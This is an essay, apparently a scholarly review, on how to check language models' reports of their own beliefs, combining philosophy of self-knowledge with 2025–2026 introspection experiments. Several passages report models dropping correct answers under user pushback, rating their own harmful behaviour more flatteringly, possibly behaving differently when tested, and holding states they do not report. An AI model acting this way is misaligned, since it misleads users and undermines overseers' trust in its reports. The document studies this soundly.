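"The test will fail" is very different from a move in a board game. Predicting the next word rewards a model for tracking text, and the text may be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback can fill this gap. In the 2025 version of their argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise, this training selects internal states partly because they help to produce factually accurate answers, which gives those states the function of carrying information about the world. A model doesn't need a camera or a body for this, and having them would not be enough without the right kind of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything or has any conception of truth.

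This is the most promising attempt to find a fulfilment condition in the model itself, but the formula for the reward model shows its weakness. Feedback rewards the answers people prefer, which are sometimes false. So the function of the internal state might be to track what is true, or only what raters would accept as true. The frog's state raised the same difficulty. The argument is stronger if developers run the test and reward the model according to the result. The reward then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a state that helped the model predict failures would have been selected because tests really failed.

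### Divisions within each camp

Writers who agree on whether meaning starts from role or from reference can still disagree about language models. Piantadosi and Hill start from role and think that models have meaning, while Fenoglio and Sambrotta also start from role but deny that models take part in the practice that creates it. Bender and Koller, Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and Mandelkern and Linzen all think that meaning requires a relation to the world, but Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's words may well have one. Some writers fit neither camp. Millière and Buckner report that Emma Borg thinks a model's words get their meaning through deference to other speakers, though she denies that the model has any intentionality of its own, and Arai and Tsugawa cite her as suggesting an inferentialist account.

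Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, makes the strongest claim for the models, that they understand language and do not merely simulate understanding. He argues in part that even mechanical work with symbols requires a system to identify each symbol and its position, and he counts this as a minimal kind of semantic content. That is too little to give a sentence a fulfilment condition, because a system could identify every letter of "The test will fail" without anything connecting the sentence to a test.

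By 2026 philosophers had not agreed on an answer, but much of their disagreement came from addressing different questions. There is a fairly strong case that "The test will fail" has a fulfilment condition as a sentence of English, given the history of its words and a conversation that settles which test is meant, even if the model is only a sophisticated copier. Whether the model has undertaken a commitment depends largely on how people treat it, and at present they do not treat it as they treat one another. Whether it has an internal state that the test's failure would fulfil is a separate question, best pursued through experiments like those on Othello-GPT. The answers can differ, since a model could write "The test will fail" while an internal state that guides its work on the code represents the test as one that will pass.

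## What checking a self-reported belief involves

Suppose the model writes "I expect the test to fail", while the internal state guiding its work represents that the test will pass. If that state is the model's expectation, the self-report is false even if the test does fail. Running the test checks the forecast, but not the self-report.

### Three separate checks

When a person says "I expect that p", one can check whether p comes about, whether her words mean that p, and whether she actually has that expectation. These checks can give different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) points out that British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round. Rose, who is British, tells an American guest "I expect there'll be chicory in the salad", and the salad arrives with the leaves that she calls chicory and he calls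 endive. The guest thinks Rose was wrong, but only because he misunderstood which leaves she meant.

What happens can also differ from what the speaker expected even when it matches what they said, as when someone who is sure of sunshine says "I expect rain" and it rains.

The check on meaning has to come first, because nobody can find out whether p has come about, or whether Rose expected it, without knowing what p is.

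### Ten programs

The same distinctions apply to numerical forecasts. Suppose a system reads ten programs, says of each "I expect this to fail, with probability 0.8", and eight of them fail. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome | Number of programs | Squared error for each | Total |
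|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Passes | 2 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 1.28 |

The total is 1.6, so the mean Brier score is 0.16. Saying 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

A second system never opens the programs. It has a record showing that 80% of earlier programs failed, and it prints the same sentence with the same number each time. It also scores 0.16, because the score depends only on the numbers and the outcomes. At most, this system has one general belief about programs of this kind. It has no separate belief about the seventh program, although it printed a sentence about it.

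A third system might give 0.95 to the eight programs that fail and 0.2 to the two that pass. Its score would be 0.01, and to score this well regularly it would need information that differs between programs. But that information might just be each program's length, and the words "I expect" might come from a template that a programmer wrote. A bad score does not show that a self-report was false, either. If only two of the ten programs had failed, a person who said 0.8 each time would have scored 0.52, but she might still have reported her confidence accurately.

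The Brier score does give honest forecasters a reason to say what they think. If someone's confidence is *q* and she reports *r*, the score she should expect is:

*q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²*

This is lowest when *r* equals *q*. Exaggerating 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it by 0.01 on average. But the formula applies only if there is a confidence of *q* to report, and it is unclear whether the system that never opens the programs has one.

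### Expressing an expectation

To check whether someone is in the state she reports, it helps to know what kind of statement her report is. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein notes that "I am expecting him" can mean either that the speaker is eagerly waiting or just that she would be surprised if the man didn't come. He also imagines someone who watches a fuse burn and whispers, "It'll go off now". These words do not describe a feeling, but they and their tone may show what he feels.

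Philosophers call a spontaneous statement of this kind an avowal. The speaker hasn't gathered evidence about herself, so it would usually be odd to ask how she knows that she is expecting him. But the same words can also report something a speaker has discovered about herself. Wittgenstein says that "I'm longing to see him!" may be an outburst, or a conclusion someone reaches by observing herself, surprised that she still longs to see him after all that has happened. He thinks the difference lies in what led up to the words.

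On this view, one checks a self-reported belief by looking at the speaker's circumstances and behaviour rather than by asking the speaker for evidence. If a man whispers that something is about to explode, one checks whether an explosion was likely and whether he also stepped back. Wittgenstein asks what counts as a criterion for being in a state such as expectation, and says that an expectation is embedded in the situation from which it arises.

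According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), the most radical version of this view, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, treats avowals as neither true nor false, like winces. There would then be nothing to find out by the third check. That is hard to accept, because "I expect him" can be a lie, and because people reason from it, as in "If she expects him, she'll have laid another place". Dorit Bar-On avoids this problem by holding that an avowal comes directly from the state, as a wince does, but also states, truly or falsely, that the speaker is in it.

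Listeners normally presume that avowals, such as "I believe it's raining", are true. Someone who replies "No, you don't" seems not to have understood how people talk about their minds. This presumption is reasonable for people, whose avowals mostly fit the rest of what they do. It has less support for language models, because developers train them on text full of human avowals. A model could therefore write "I expect" where a person would, whether or not it had an expectation.

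### Learning about oneself from the outside

Russell holds that speakers have no such authority about their desires. Baumann quotes him as saying that people can discover their own motives only in the way they discover other people's, by observing actions and inferring a desire that would explain them.

Russell allowed that people know their own toothaches, and what they are thinking, more directly than anyone else can. But he thought they were often too lazy to observe their own wishes, and instead credited themselves with whatever wishes the current theory of human nature would lead them to expect. He joked that people's wishes used to be virtuous but had become desperately wicked since Freud.

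A language model's training text contains a lot of theory about what speakers want and expect, and the model could use it to produce a plausible self-report. The report might even be true, if the theory happened to fit the model.

Modern philosophers hold similar views of human self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". To find out whether she wants another child, she imagines holding a newborn and notices whether this makes her happy. Psychological experiments give some support to such views. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who said they preferred a product for its quality, although all the products were identical and the product's position seemed to have determined their choice. But Wilson later accepted that this work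 concerned only the unconscious causes of people's decisions. It shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but it doesn't show that they are often wrong about what they expect.

Baumann notes that identifying a desire's content with its fulfilment condition does not by itself imply anything about how people know their desires. So someone could agree with Wittgenstein about what would fulfil a wish and with Russell about how people find out what they wish for.

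### Can a speaker be wrong about her own commitments?

Suppose Ada says "I expect the train at noon". An inferentialist can check whether she does expect it by seeing whether she accepts that the train will arrive before one, gets to the platform in time, and takes the claim back if the train hasn't come by ten past twelve. The same checks work for a model, as long as it can draw conclusions and act on them.

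One might object that inferentialism makes a speaker's self-report trivially true. If believing something means being committed to it, and saying "I expect the train at noon" commits her to the claim that the train will come at noon, then her report seems to be true whenever she makes it.

Brandom can reply that speakers do not decide what their commitments involve, as the case of the child who cannot tell the time showed. *The Space of Reasons*, an online discussion of his work, gives the example of a speaker who decides whether to claim that a coin is copper, while the people she recognises as experts on metals determine what follows from that claim and what it rules out. Similarly, Ada might wrongly say that she has no expectation about who will be on the platform at noon, because she has forgotten saying that Ben is on the train and never misses his stop.

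This shows that a speaker can be wrong about what she is committed to, but it only partly answers the objection. If Ada is lying about the train, she does not expect it at noon, but she is still committed to its coming then, just as someone who makes a promise he doesn't intend to keep is still bound by it. So an inferentialist who wants to check for an expectation, and not just a commitment, also has to find out whether Ada is disposed to reason and act as the commitment requires. If she has booked a taxi because she thinks there will be no train, she does not have the expectation she reports.

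Ada's listeners can check her commitments by finding out what she said, asking the relevant experts what follows from it, and seeing whether she accepts criticism when she fails to live up to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Akeel Bilgrami thinks that being prepared to criticise oneself for such failures is part of having a belief at all. The opposite objection is that commitments are impossible to check, because no description of Ada's movements can establish what she ought to do, and each listener keeps a different record of what she is committed to. Her listeners don't have to rely on her movements, though, and if they disagree about what follows from her claim, they can argue about that as they would about anything else.

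Victoria McGeer's account creates a practical difficulty for these tests. She holds that when people say what they believe or want, they commit themselves to acting accordingly, and then make their behaviour fit. A man who announces that he expects rain may take an umbrella partly to avoid looking foolish, so his taking it is weak evidence that he expected rain before he spoke. The same can happen with a language model, because whatever it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. With a model, however, one can check for this by running a second copy from the same starting point, without asking for a self-report, and seeing whether it acts in the same way.

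### Knowing one's thoughts without knowing one's surroundings

On a referential account, even a complete transcript is not enough to determine what a speaker expects. Rose and an American might say exactly the same things about chicory and expect different leaves, so one also has to know which community Rose learned the word from. For a model, depending on the theory, one might need to know where its words came from, what its internal states did during training, or what it would do if it had other goals.

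One objection is that if content depends on surroundings, Rose may have to investigate hers to know what she expects. The simplest argument for this is that her surroundings help to determine her thought, so she must know about them to know the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* reports that philosophers usually reject this argument, because one can know something without knowing the conditions that make the knowledge possible.

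Another argument, from Michael McKinsey, tries to derive an absurdity from two assumptions about Nell, who drew water from a barrel in 1750. The first is that she could know by reflection alone that she was thinking about water. The second is that she could also know by reflection that nobody can think about water unless there is some, or at least a community that talks about it. She could then deduce that water or such a community exists, which nobody should be able to learn by reflection alone. But the second assumption is doubtful. Tyler Burge suggested that someone alone in a world without water might still come to think about it by working out a theory of molecules made of hydrogen and oxygen. If that is possible, Nell does not learn by reflection that water or such a community must exist.

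In a third argument, which is harder to answer, someone secretly moves Nell to Twin Earth in her sleep. At first her word "water" still stands for the liquid at home, but after she has spent years drinking and discussing XYZ, it comes to stand for XYZ. She notices no change. Since she could not tell a thought about water from a thought about XYZ, it seems she never knew which she was having.

Burge replied in 1988 that making some judgements is enough to make them true. Suppose Nell judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". To make this judgement she has to think that water is wet, and that is all it takes for the judgement to be true. If the move has changed what she means by "water", it has changed it in both the thought and her judgement about it, so the judgement is still true whether or not she can tell the two liquids apart.

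Burge's guarantee applies to what Nell has in mind when she reports an expectation, but not to whether she expects it. When she says "I expect that water will come out", she uses "water" just as she would in the forecast "Water will come out", so she cannot be wrong about which liquid she means. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the guarantee covers only the thought she is having at that moment, and "thinking" here does not imply believing. Nell can think that water will come out while only hoping that it will.

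Paul Boghossian replied with an argument about memory. If Nell has forgotten nothing, then she still knows everything she knew on Earth. She has forgotten nothing. But on Twin Earth she does not know that she once thought about water, because all her "water" thoughts are now about XYZ. So she did not know it on Earth either. The first premise is the weak one. Nell may have lost the knowledge because the meaning of her word changed, not because her memory failed.

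Still, the argument shows a real difficulty with old records. Suppose an American moves to London and gradually picks up the British use of "chicory" without noticing. Years later she finds a letter in which she wrote "I expect there'll be chicory at the wedding". She remembers writing it but misunderstands which leaves she expected. Anyone checking the letter has to read "chicory" as she meant it when she wrote it.

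She could also make a mistake in reasoning. She might infer from "Chicory made me ill in Ohio" and "This is chicory" that the leaves on her plate are the kind that made her ill. Each thought may be true, but the inference is bad because the two thoughts are about different leaves. Boghossian complained that judgements like Burge's would not reveal such mistakes, and called them a "hollow" kind of self-knowledge (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*). His complaint seems right, but people often need a dictionary or another speaker to discover that they have been using a word in two ways, so it would be strange if introspection could always reveal this.

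### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans noticed that people often answer questions about their beliefs without considering their own minds. Someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" thinks about armies and alliances, just as they would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this method transparency, because one looks through the belief to what it is about. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes accounts based on this idea as among the more promising recent explanations of self-knowledge.

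Alex Byrne describes the method as an inference from "p" to "I believe that p". This is generally a poor form of inference, because many things are true that a given person does not believe. But inferring something from a premise requires believing the premise, so anyone who reasons in this way reaches a true conclusion. If Ada reads the departure board, concludes that the train will be late and adds "so I believe it will be late", she is right about her belief even if the train arrives on time.

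It is debatable whether Ada has introspected. Her belief about the train starts the inference, but her attention is on the board. In Jordi Fernández's version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what she sees on the board leads separately to her belief that the train will be late and to her self-report. The two therefore agree, although she does not infer the self-report from the belief. On this version, her self-report is correct without depending on the belief it reports, so it does not count as introspection.

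Gertler (2011) objects in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* that the method may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Suppose a man is walking to the station on a public holiday when a neighbour asks whether he expects the trains to be running. He thinks about it and says "No, I suppose I don't". This is true by the time he says it, but a minute earlier he was on his way to catch a train. He could not avoid forming a new belief by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because he would first have to know which conclusions he had already drawn. So his walk to the station is better evidence of what he expected before the question than his answer is.

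The method also works less well for the ten programs. Concluding that a program will fail is a reason to say "I believe it will fail", but not "I am 80% confident that it will fail". A system could instead work out how strongly the code supports a failure and report that number, but the number would measure the strength of the evidence, which may differ from the system's confidence if the system is too cautious or too bold.

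A language model can easily follow Evans's method. If asked whether it believes a test will fail, it can examine the code and put "I believe" in front of its answer. It would then rarely write anything as odd as "The test will fail, but I don't believe it will". Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational creature unable to recognise its own beliefs would fall into contradictions of this kind. But a system that always answered by considering the code would avoid them even without that ability, so their absence is not good evidence of introspection.

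Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat transparency as a separate and easier kind of self-knowledge. They set two conditions for introspection in a stronger sense. First, the self-report must depend on internal states and not be derivable from the input alone. If a model is more confident that long programs will fail, anyone, including the model, could predict its confidence by counting lines. Second, the model must represent its own state, not just use it. A model that labels a film review "positive" uses its internal states to do so, but nobody thinks it is reporting on them.

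The second condition is hard to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the network's activity passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring the state in the sense they mean. They conclude that accuracy is not enough, and that researchers will eventually need evidence about how the model is organised inside.

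For checking a particular self-report, though, the first condition matters more. A driver can rely on a petrol gauge because the needle moves with the level in the tank, even though the gauge does not represent itself as measuring anything. A model's statement "I expect the test to fail" could be useful in the same way if it depended on the internal state that guides the model's work on the code. To test this, a researcher would have to change that state while keeping the input text the same, and see whether the statement changed.

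## Tests of language models' reports about themselves

Researchers have carried out experiments of this kind since 2025. Other researchers have compared a model's reports with what it says and does elsewhere, as an inferentialist would recommend. Hardly any of these studies concern expectations about outside events, such as whether a piece of code will fail its test. Most concern a model's own tendencies, or words and moods that researchers have planted in it, so they bear only indirectly on a report such as "I expect the test to fail".

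### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three more capable ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of the nine evaluations measured how often, in each subject, a model abandoned a correct answer to an exam question after the user objected. The researchers also asked the model to predict how often it would do this. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

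The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 if they are no guide to it.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
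| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves, given after seeing the questions, correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). If models knew their own tendencies, each model's answers should fit its own behaviour best. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Russell had a similar complaint about people's accounts of their own wishes. Another result supports his preference for outside observers. When the models and Claude Sonnet 4 were given the same records of the models' past behaviour, Claude predicted the models' behaviour better than they did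 (0.28 against 0.19).

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. Given only a description, models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

In some of the evaluations, there was little for a model to know about itself in particular; for example, models tend to find the same exam subjects hard. They differ much more when they act as agents that must follow a policy. In the two evaluations of this kind, models' answers about themselves scored higher than their answers about AI agents in general (0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers scored about as high or higher (0.24 and 0.21), so this is not good evidence of self-knowledge either.

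"I would give way in a tenth of cases" is a forecast about the speaker, so this study mainly makes the first of the three checks, whether the speaker's prediction comes true. A model could expect to keep its answer and still give way, as people do. The model's behaviour bears more on the third check, whether the speaker has the belief she reports. If a model says it believes an answer and then drops it when someone objects without giving a reason, it has not treated the answer as a commitment.

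Models that suspect a test may also behave differently in it, and Blandfort and Pawar had no way of detecting this. Several of the more capable models varied very little in their behaviour as agents, and it is unclear from the results whether they would behave the same way outside a test. If they would behave differently, a model that accurately predicted its ordinary behaviour would score badly.

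### Hedging and taking things back

On Brandom's account, people should not assert a claim more strongly than their reasons allow. In April 2026, Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure whether models do so. The study compared 75 essays by models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. For each essay it gives three rates per sentence. R is the rate of rhetorical devices, such as three parallel phrases in a row, and G is the rate of genuine hedges, such as "may" and "some studies suggest". P is the rate of "performed" hesitancy, meaning phrases that sound uncertain but do not point to any evidence. The score combines them:

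*score = R × P / (G + 1)*

The models' essays averaged 0.017, compared with 0.009 for the experts' and 0.012 for the other people's. Performed hesitancy was about twice as common in the models' essays. The four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did not differ significantly from one another.

But this formula is a poor measure of overstatement. An essay without any performed hesitancy scores zero, however sweeping its claims. One of Bakhshi's examples of an overblown claim, which begins "Without question", would apparently score zero. Nobody checked whether the essays' claims were well supported. A language model did the counting, and nobody formally compared its counts with those of human coders. So the study makes none of the three checks. It might have made the third if it had also measured how uncertain the models were, since "perhaps" can express uncertainty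 much as "I expect" expresses an expectation.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad looked for retractions in a single conversation with a Claude Sonnet model in November 2025. The model argued against banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, saying in part that they can give people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these AI companions make users more withdrawn and damage their mental health. The model agreed that such findings would conflict with what it had said and would make a ban easier to defend, but never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model can describe a retraction but did not clearly make one.

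This seems a little harsh, since the studies were hypothetical and a careful person might also have answered conditionally. Muhammad admits that everyday conversation rarely meets the standard either. Still, an inferentialist would consider this the right kind of evidence for the third check, because someone who believes a claim should be ready to withdraw it when she accepts evidence against it. A better test would give many models real evidence and compare their responses with people's.

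### Planting a thought

In concept injection, researchers add a known pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) tried this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and first published the results in October 2025. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when a model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the pattern while the model read the question and while it replied.

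With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from what it had already written. In one failed trial, he injected "ocean" and the model said it detected nothing, adding that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

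To check whether injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. He found no increase in yes answers. But the reports depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed what he injected.

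These results bear on the third check because the report changes with the internal state while the text stays the same. Lindsey requires more than this for introspection. The report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not depend on the model reading its own earlier output. It must also come from a representation of the state, not just from an impulse to say "bread". He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence that the last requirement is met.

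Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-reports because it concerns what a model intended. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually said that it was an accident. It was more likely to say that it had meant to if he had injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model seems to have relied on its earlier state and not only on the text. Claude had not written the word, but its answer was not clearly false, since the injection may have given it something like an intention to say "bread".

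### Something unusual

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets their first condition for introspection, because nobody could tell from the text alone whether a concept had been injected. They doubt that it meets the second, which requires the model to represent its own state and not merely use it. In Lindsey's trials, "something has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases. A model could therefore answer correctly just by noticing that something was unusual.

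To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, but they often classified these new trials as injections. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama still chose "injection" too often and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed this version too. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, which might have done better.

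This result is evidence that the models were not detecting injections as such, but weaker evidence that they were not monitoring themselves at all. As Singh and colleagues point out, a system could represent its own states without identifying their source. A person can likewise notice that she feels anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers Singh and colleagues' criticism by providing the kind of internal evidence they asked for. It identifies components inside a network that influence whether the model reports an intervention and which position in the text it names. The study concludes that the network processes information about its own state and regulates whether to express it before answering. But an alarm could also have one part that sets it off and another that shows which door is open,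 without representing anything about itself.

### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each task, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave any false alarms in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

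The wrong guesses suggest why the two rates differ so much. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things related to the injected concept, such as "river" for "ocean", as one would expect if they had partly recognised it.

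Further experiments with Qwen support the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model detected the injection almost as often, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects something unusual, and that if it then names the right concept, it does so because the injection has gradually made it more likely to talk about that concept.

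Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show how suggestible the model was. In one setting where Qwen was good at detecting injections, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected injections into itself at a higher rate than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that models introspect. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something is going on in their minds and then make up what it was.

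This kind of introspection would not be enough for the third check. Someone who asks whether a model expects a test to fail is asking about the content of its state, and a model that can detect only that something has changed cannot distinguish expecting a failure from expecting a pass.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's reports were more sensitive to content. The researchers injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first the model detected 0.3% of the injections. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. They also measured how much information its answers gave about which of nine concepts they had injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the concepts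 were equally common, perfect identification would require log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the answers given with the document carried about a third of the information needed.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept can make it more likely to appear in later answers even if the model hasn't recognised it. They are right that this would not be introspection in a demanding sense. But someone who only wanted to know which concept was active could still use the answers if they were much more reliable than they are now.

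### What an outsider could work out

Felix Binder and colleagues instead tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider could not learn from its behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the first model did better, which suggests that it used information its behaviour did not reveal. Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in models' knowledge of language. They compared models' stated judgements about sentences, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's judgements fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted other models' probabilities.

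Song's group also questioned whether Binder's result shows self-knowledge. According to Lindsey, they argued that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey agrees that Binder's result does not require a model to be aware of its own processing, but he thinks it shows that the model has a kind of privileged access to the concepts it has learned. Lederman and Mahowald (one of Song's co-authors) add that Song's negative result was about smaller models.

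A model could also pass Binder's test by working through the hypothetical situation and reporting its answer. Singh and colleagues say that this would meet their first condition but not their second. The method resembles Evans's way of answering a question about one's beliefs by thinking about the world. It would be quite useful for the first check, since the model's predictions about itself would often come true, but it would not give the model an overall view of how it behaves. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each model was partly describing its behaviour before the training.

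The experiment most directly about belief does not meet even the first condition. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models text that contradicted something they had learned, such as text implying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each network favoured "Paris" and sorted the results into three levels. They asked the model to predict the level from examples, and took its success as evidence that it could introspect on its beliefs. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the network's initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was slightly more accurate than Llama 3 70B (50% against 46%) and clearly more accurate than Gemma 3 27B (57% against 48%). So the models may have relied on something about the names, such as how common they are.

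### Reports and choices with a common cause

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) mentions Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett's worry that a model might report a state accurately even though its report does not depend on that state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) describes a way to look for this dependence inside a network. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. The researchers gave each feature a random weight for each character. They never told the model the weights, and trained it only on which of two options the character would choose.

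In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated well with the intended weights (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Because the weights were random, the model could not have got them right by knowing what people usually want from a washing machine.

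Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they calculated which parts of its latest training contributed most to its choices and which contributed most to its reports. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. To test whether this reflected a causal difference, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tried the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

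This is the best evidence so far that a self-report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes, which is what the third check tests for. It does not yet let anyone check a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlapped and a low score is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. All the accurate reporters were built on the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the extra training may account for some of the difference. The preferences were also far simpler than most beliefs.

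### States that models do not report

A network can contain information that the model's answers leave out. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) showed this with the model OLMo 3 32B. The researchers gave it nine numbered sentences, such as "The train arrives at noon", altered the activations for one of them, and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the network's activity.

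| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model contained the information long before it could report it. Its later success seems less impressive because a probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even before training, when the network's weights were random. An alteration of this size leaves an obvious trace, and a model might learn to report it without being able to report anything else about itself. The trained model's success also depended on where the researchers made the alteration, and it was right only 37.7% of the time when they made it a few layers later. Rubin and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses the same information as their probe.

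A change inside a model sometimes affects one part of its answer but not another. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every trial when asked whether anything had changed inside it, but stated lower confidence when something had. Given a random pair of trials, one altered and one unaltered, choosing the trial with lower confidence would identify the altered one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that people overseeing such a model should read its activations and not just ask it.

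*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes a "pain state" that changes a model's behaviour and that a probe can still detect at the point where the model forms its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error. But when the researchers asked about it in various ways, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. A model's denials are therefore weak evidence for the third check. A model could falsely say "I don't expect any failures" while a state representing a failure is guiding its work.

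### The effect of asking

Asking about a state may also change it. Gertler raised this problem for people, and Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a version of it in language models. They studied eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations, and after every reply the researchers asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They trained a probe for each mood and read it twice, once over the reply before the question and once as the model began its answer.

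The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier state. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings for them fell. Even where a rating and an earlier reading were clearly related, the reading explained only about 2% of the variation in the rating. Readings taken after the question explained 13.6% in the corresponding cases. Asking the question typically moved the reading about three standard deviations from where it would have been if the conversation had continued without it. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as much.

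The ratings still depended on something inside the model. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations towards a mood, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and mood. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own mood than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rating for happiness mostly followed the probe for interest. Larger models did no better, although the largest one tested was much smaller than the leading commercial models.

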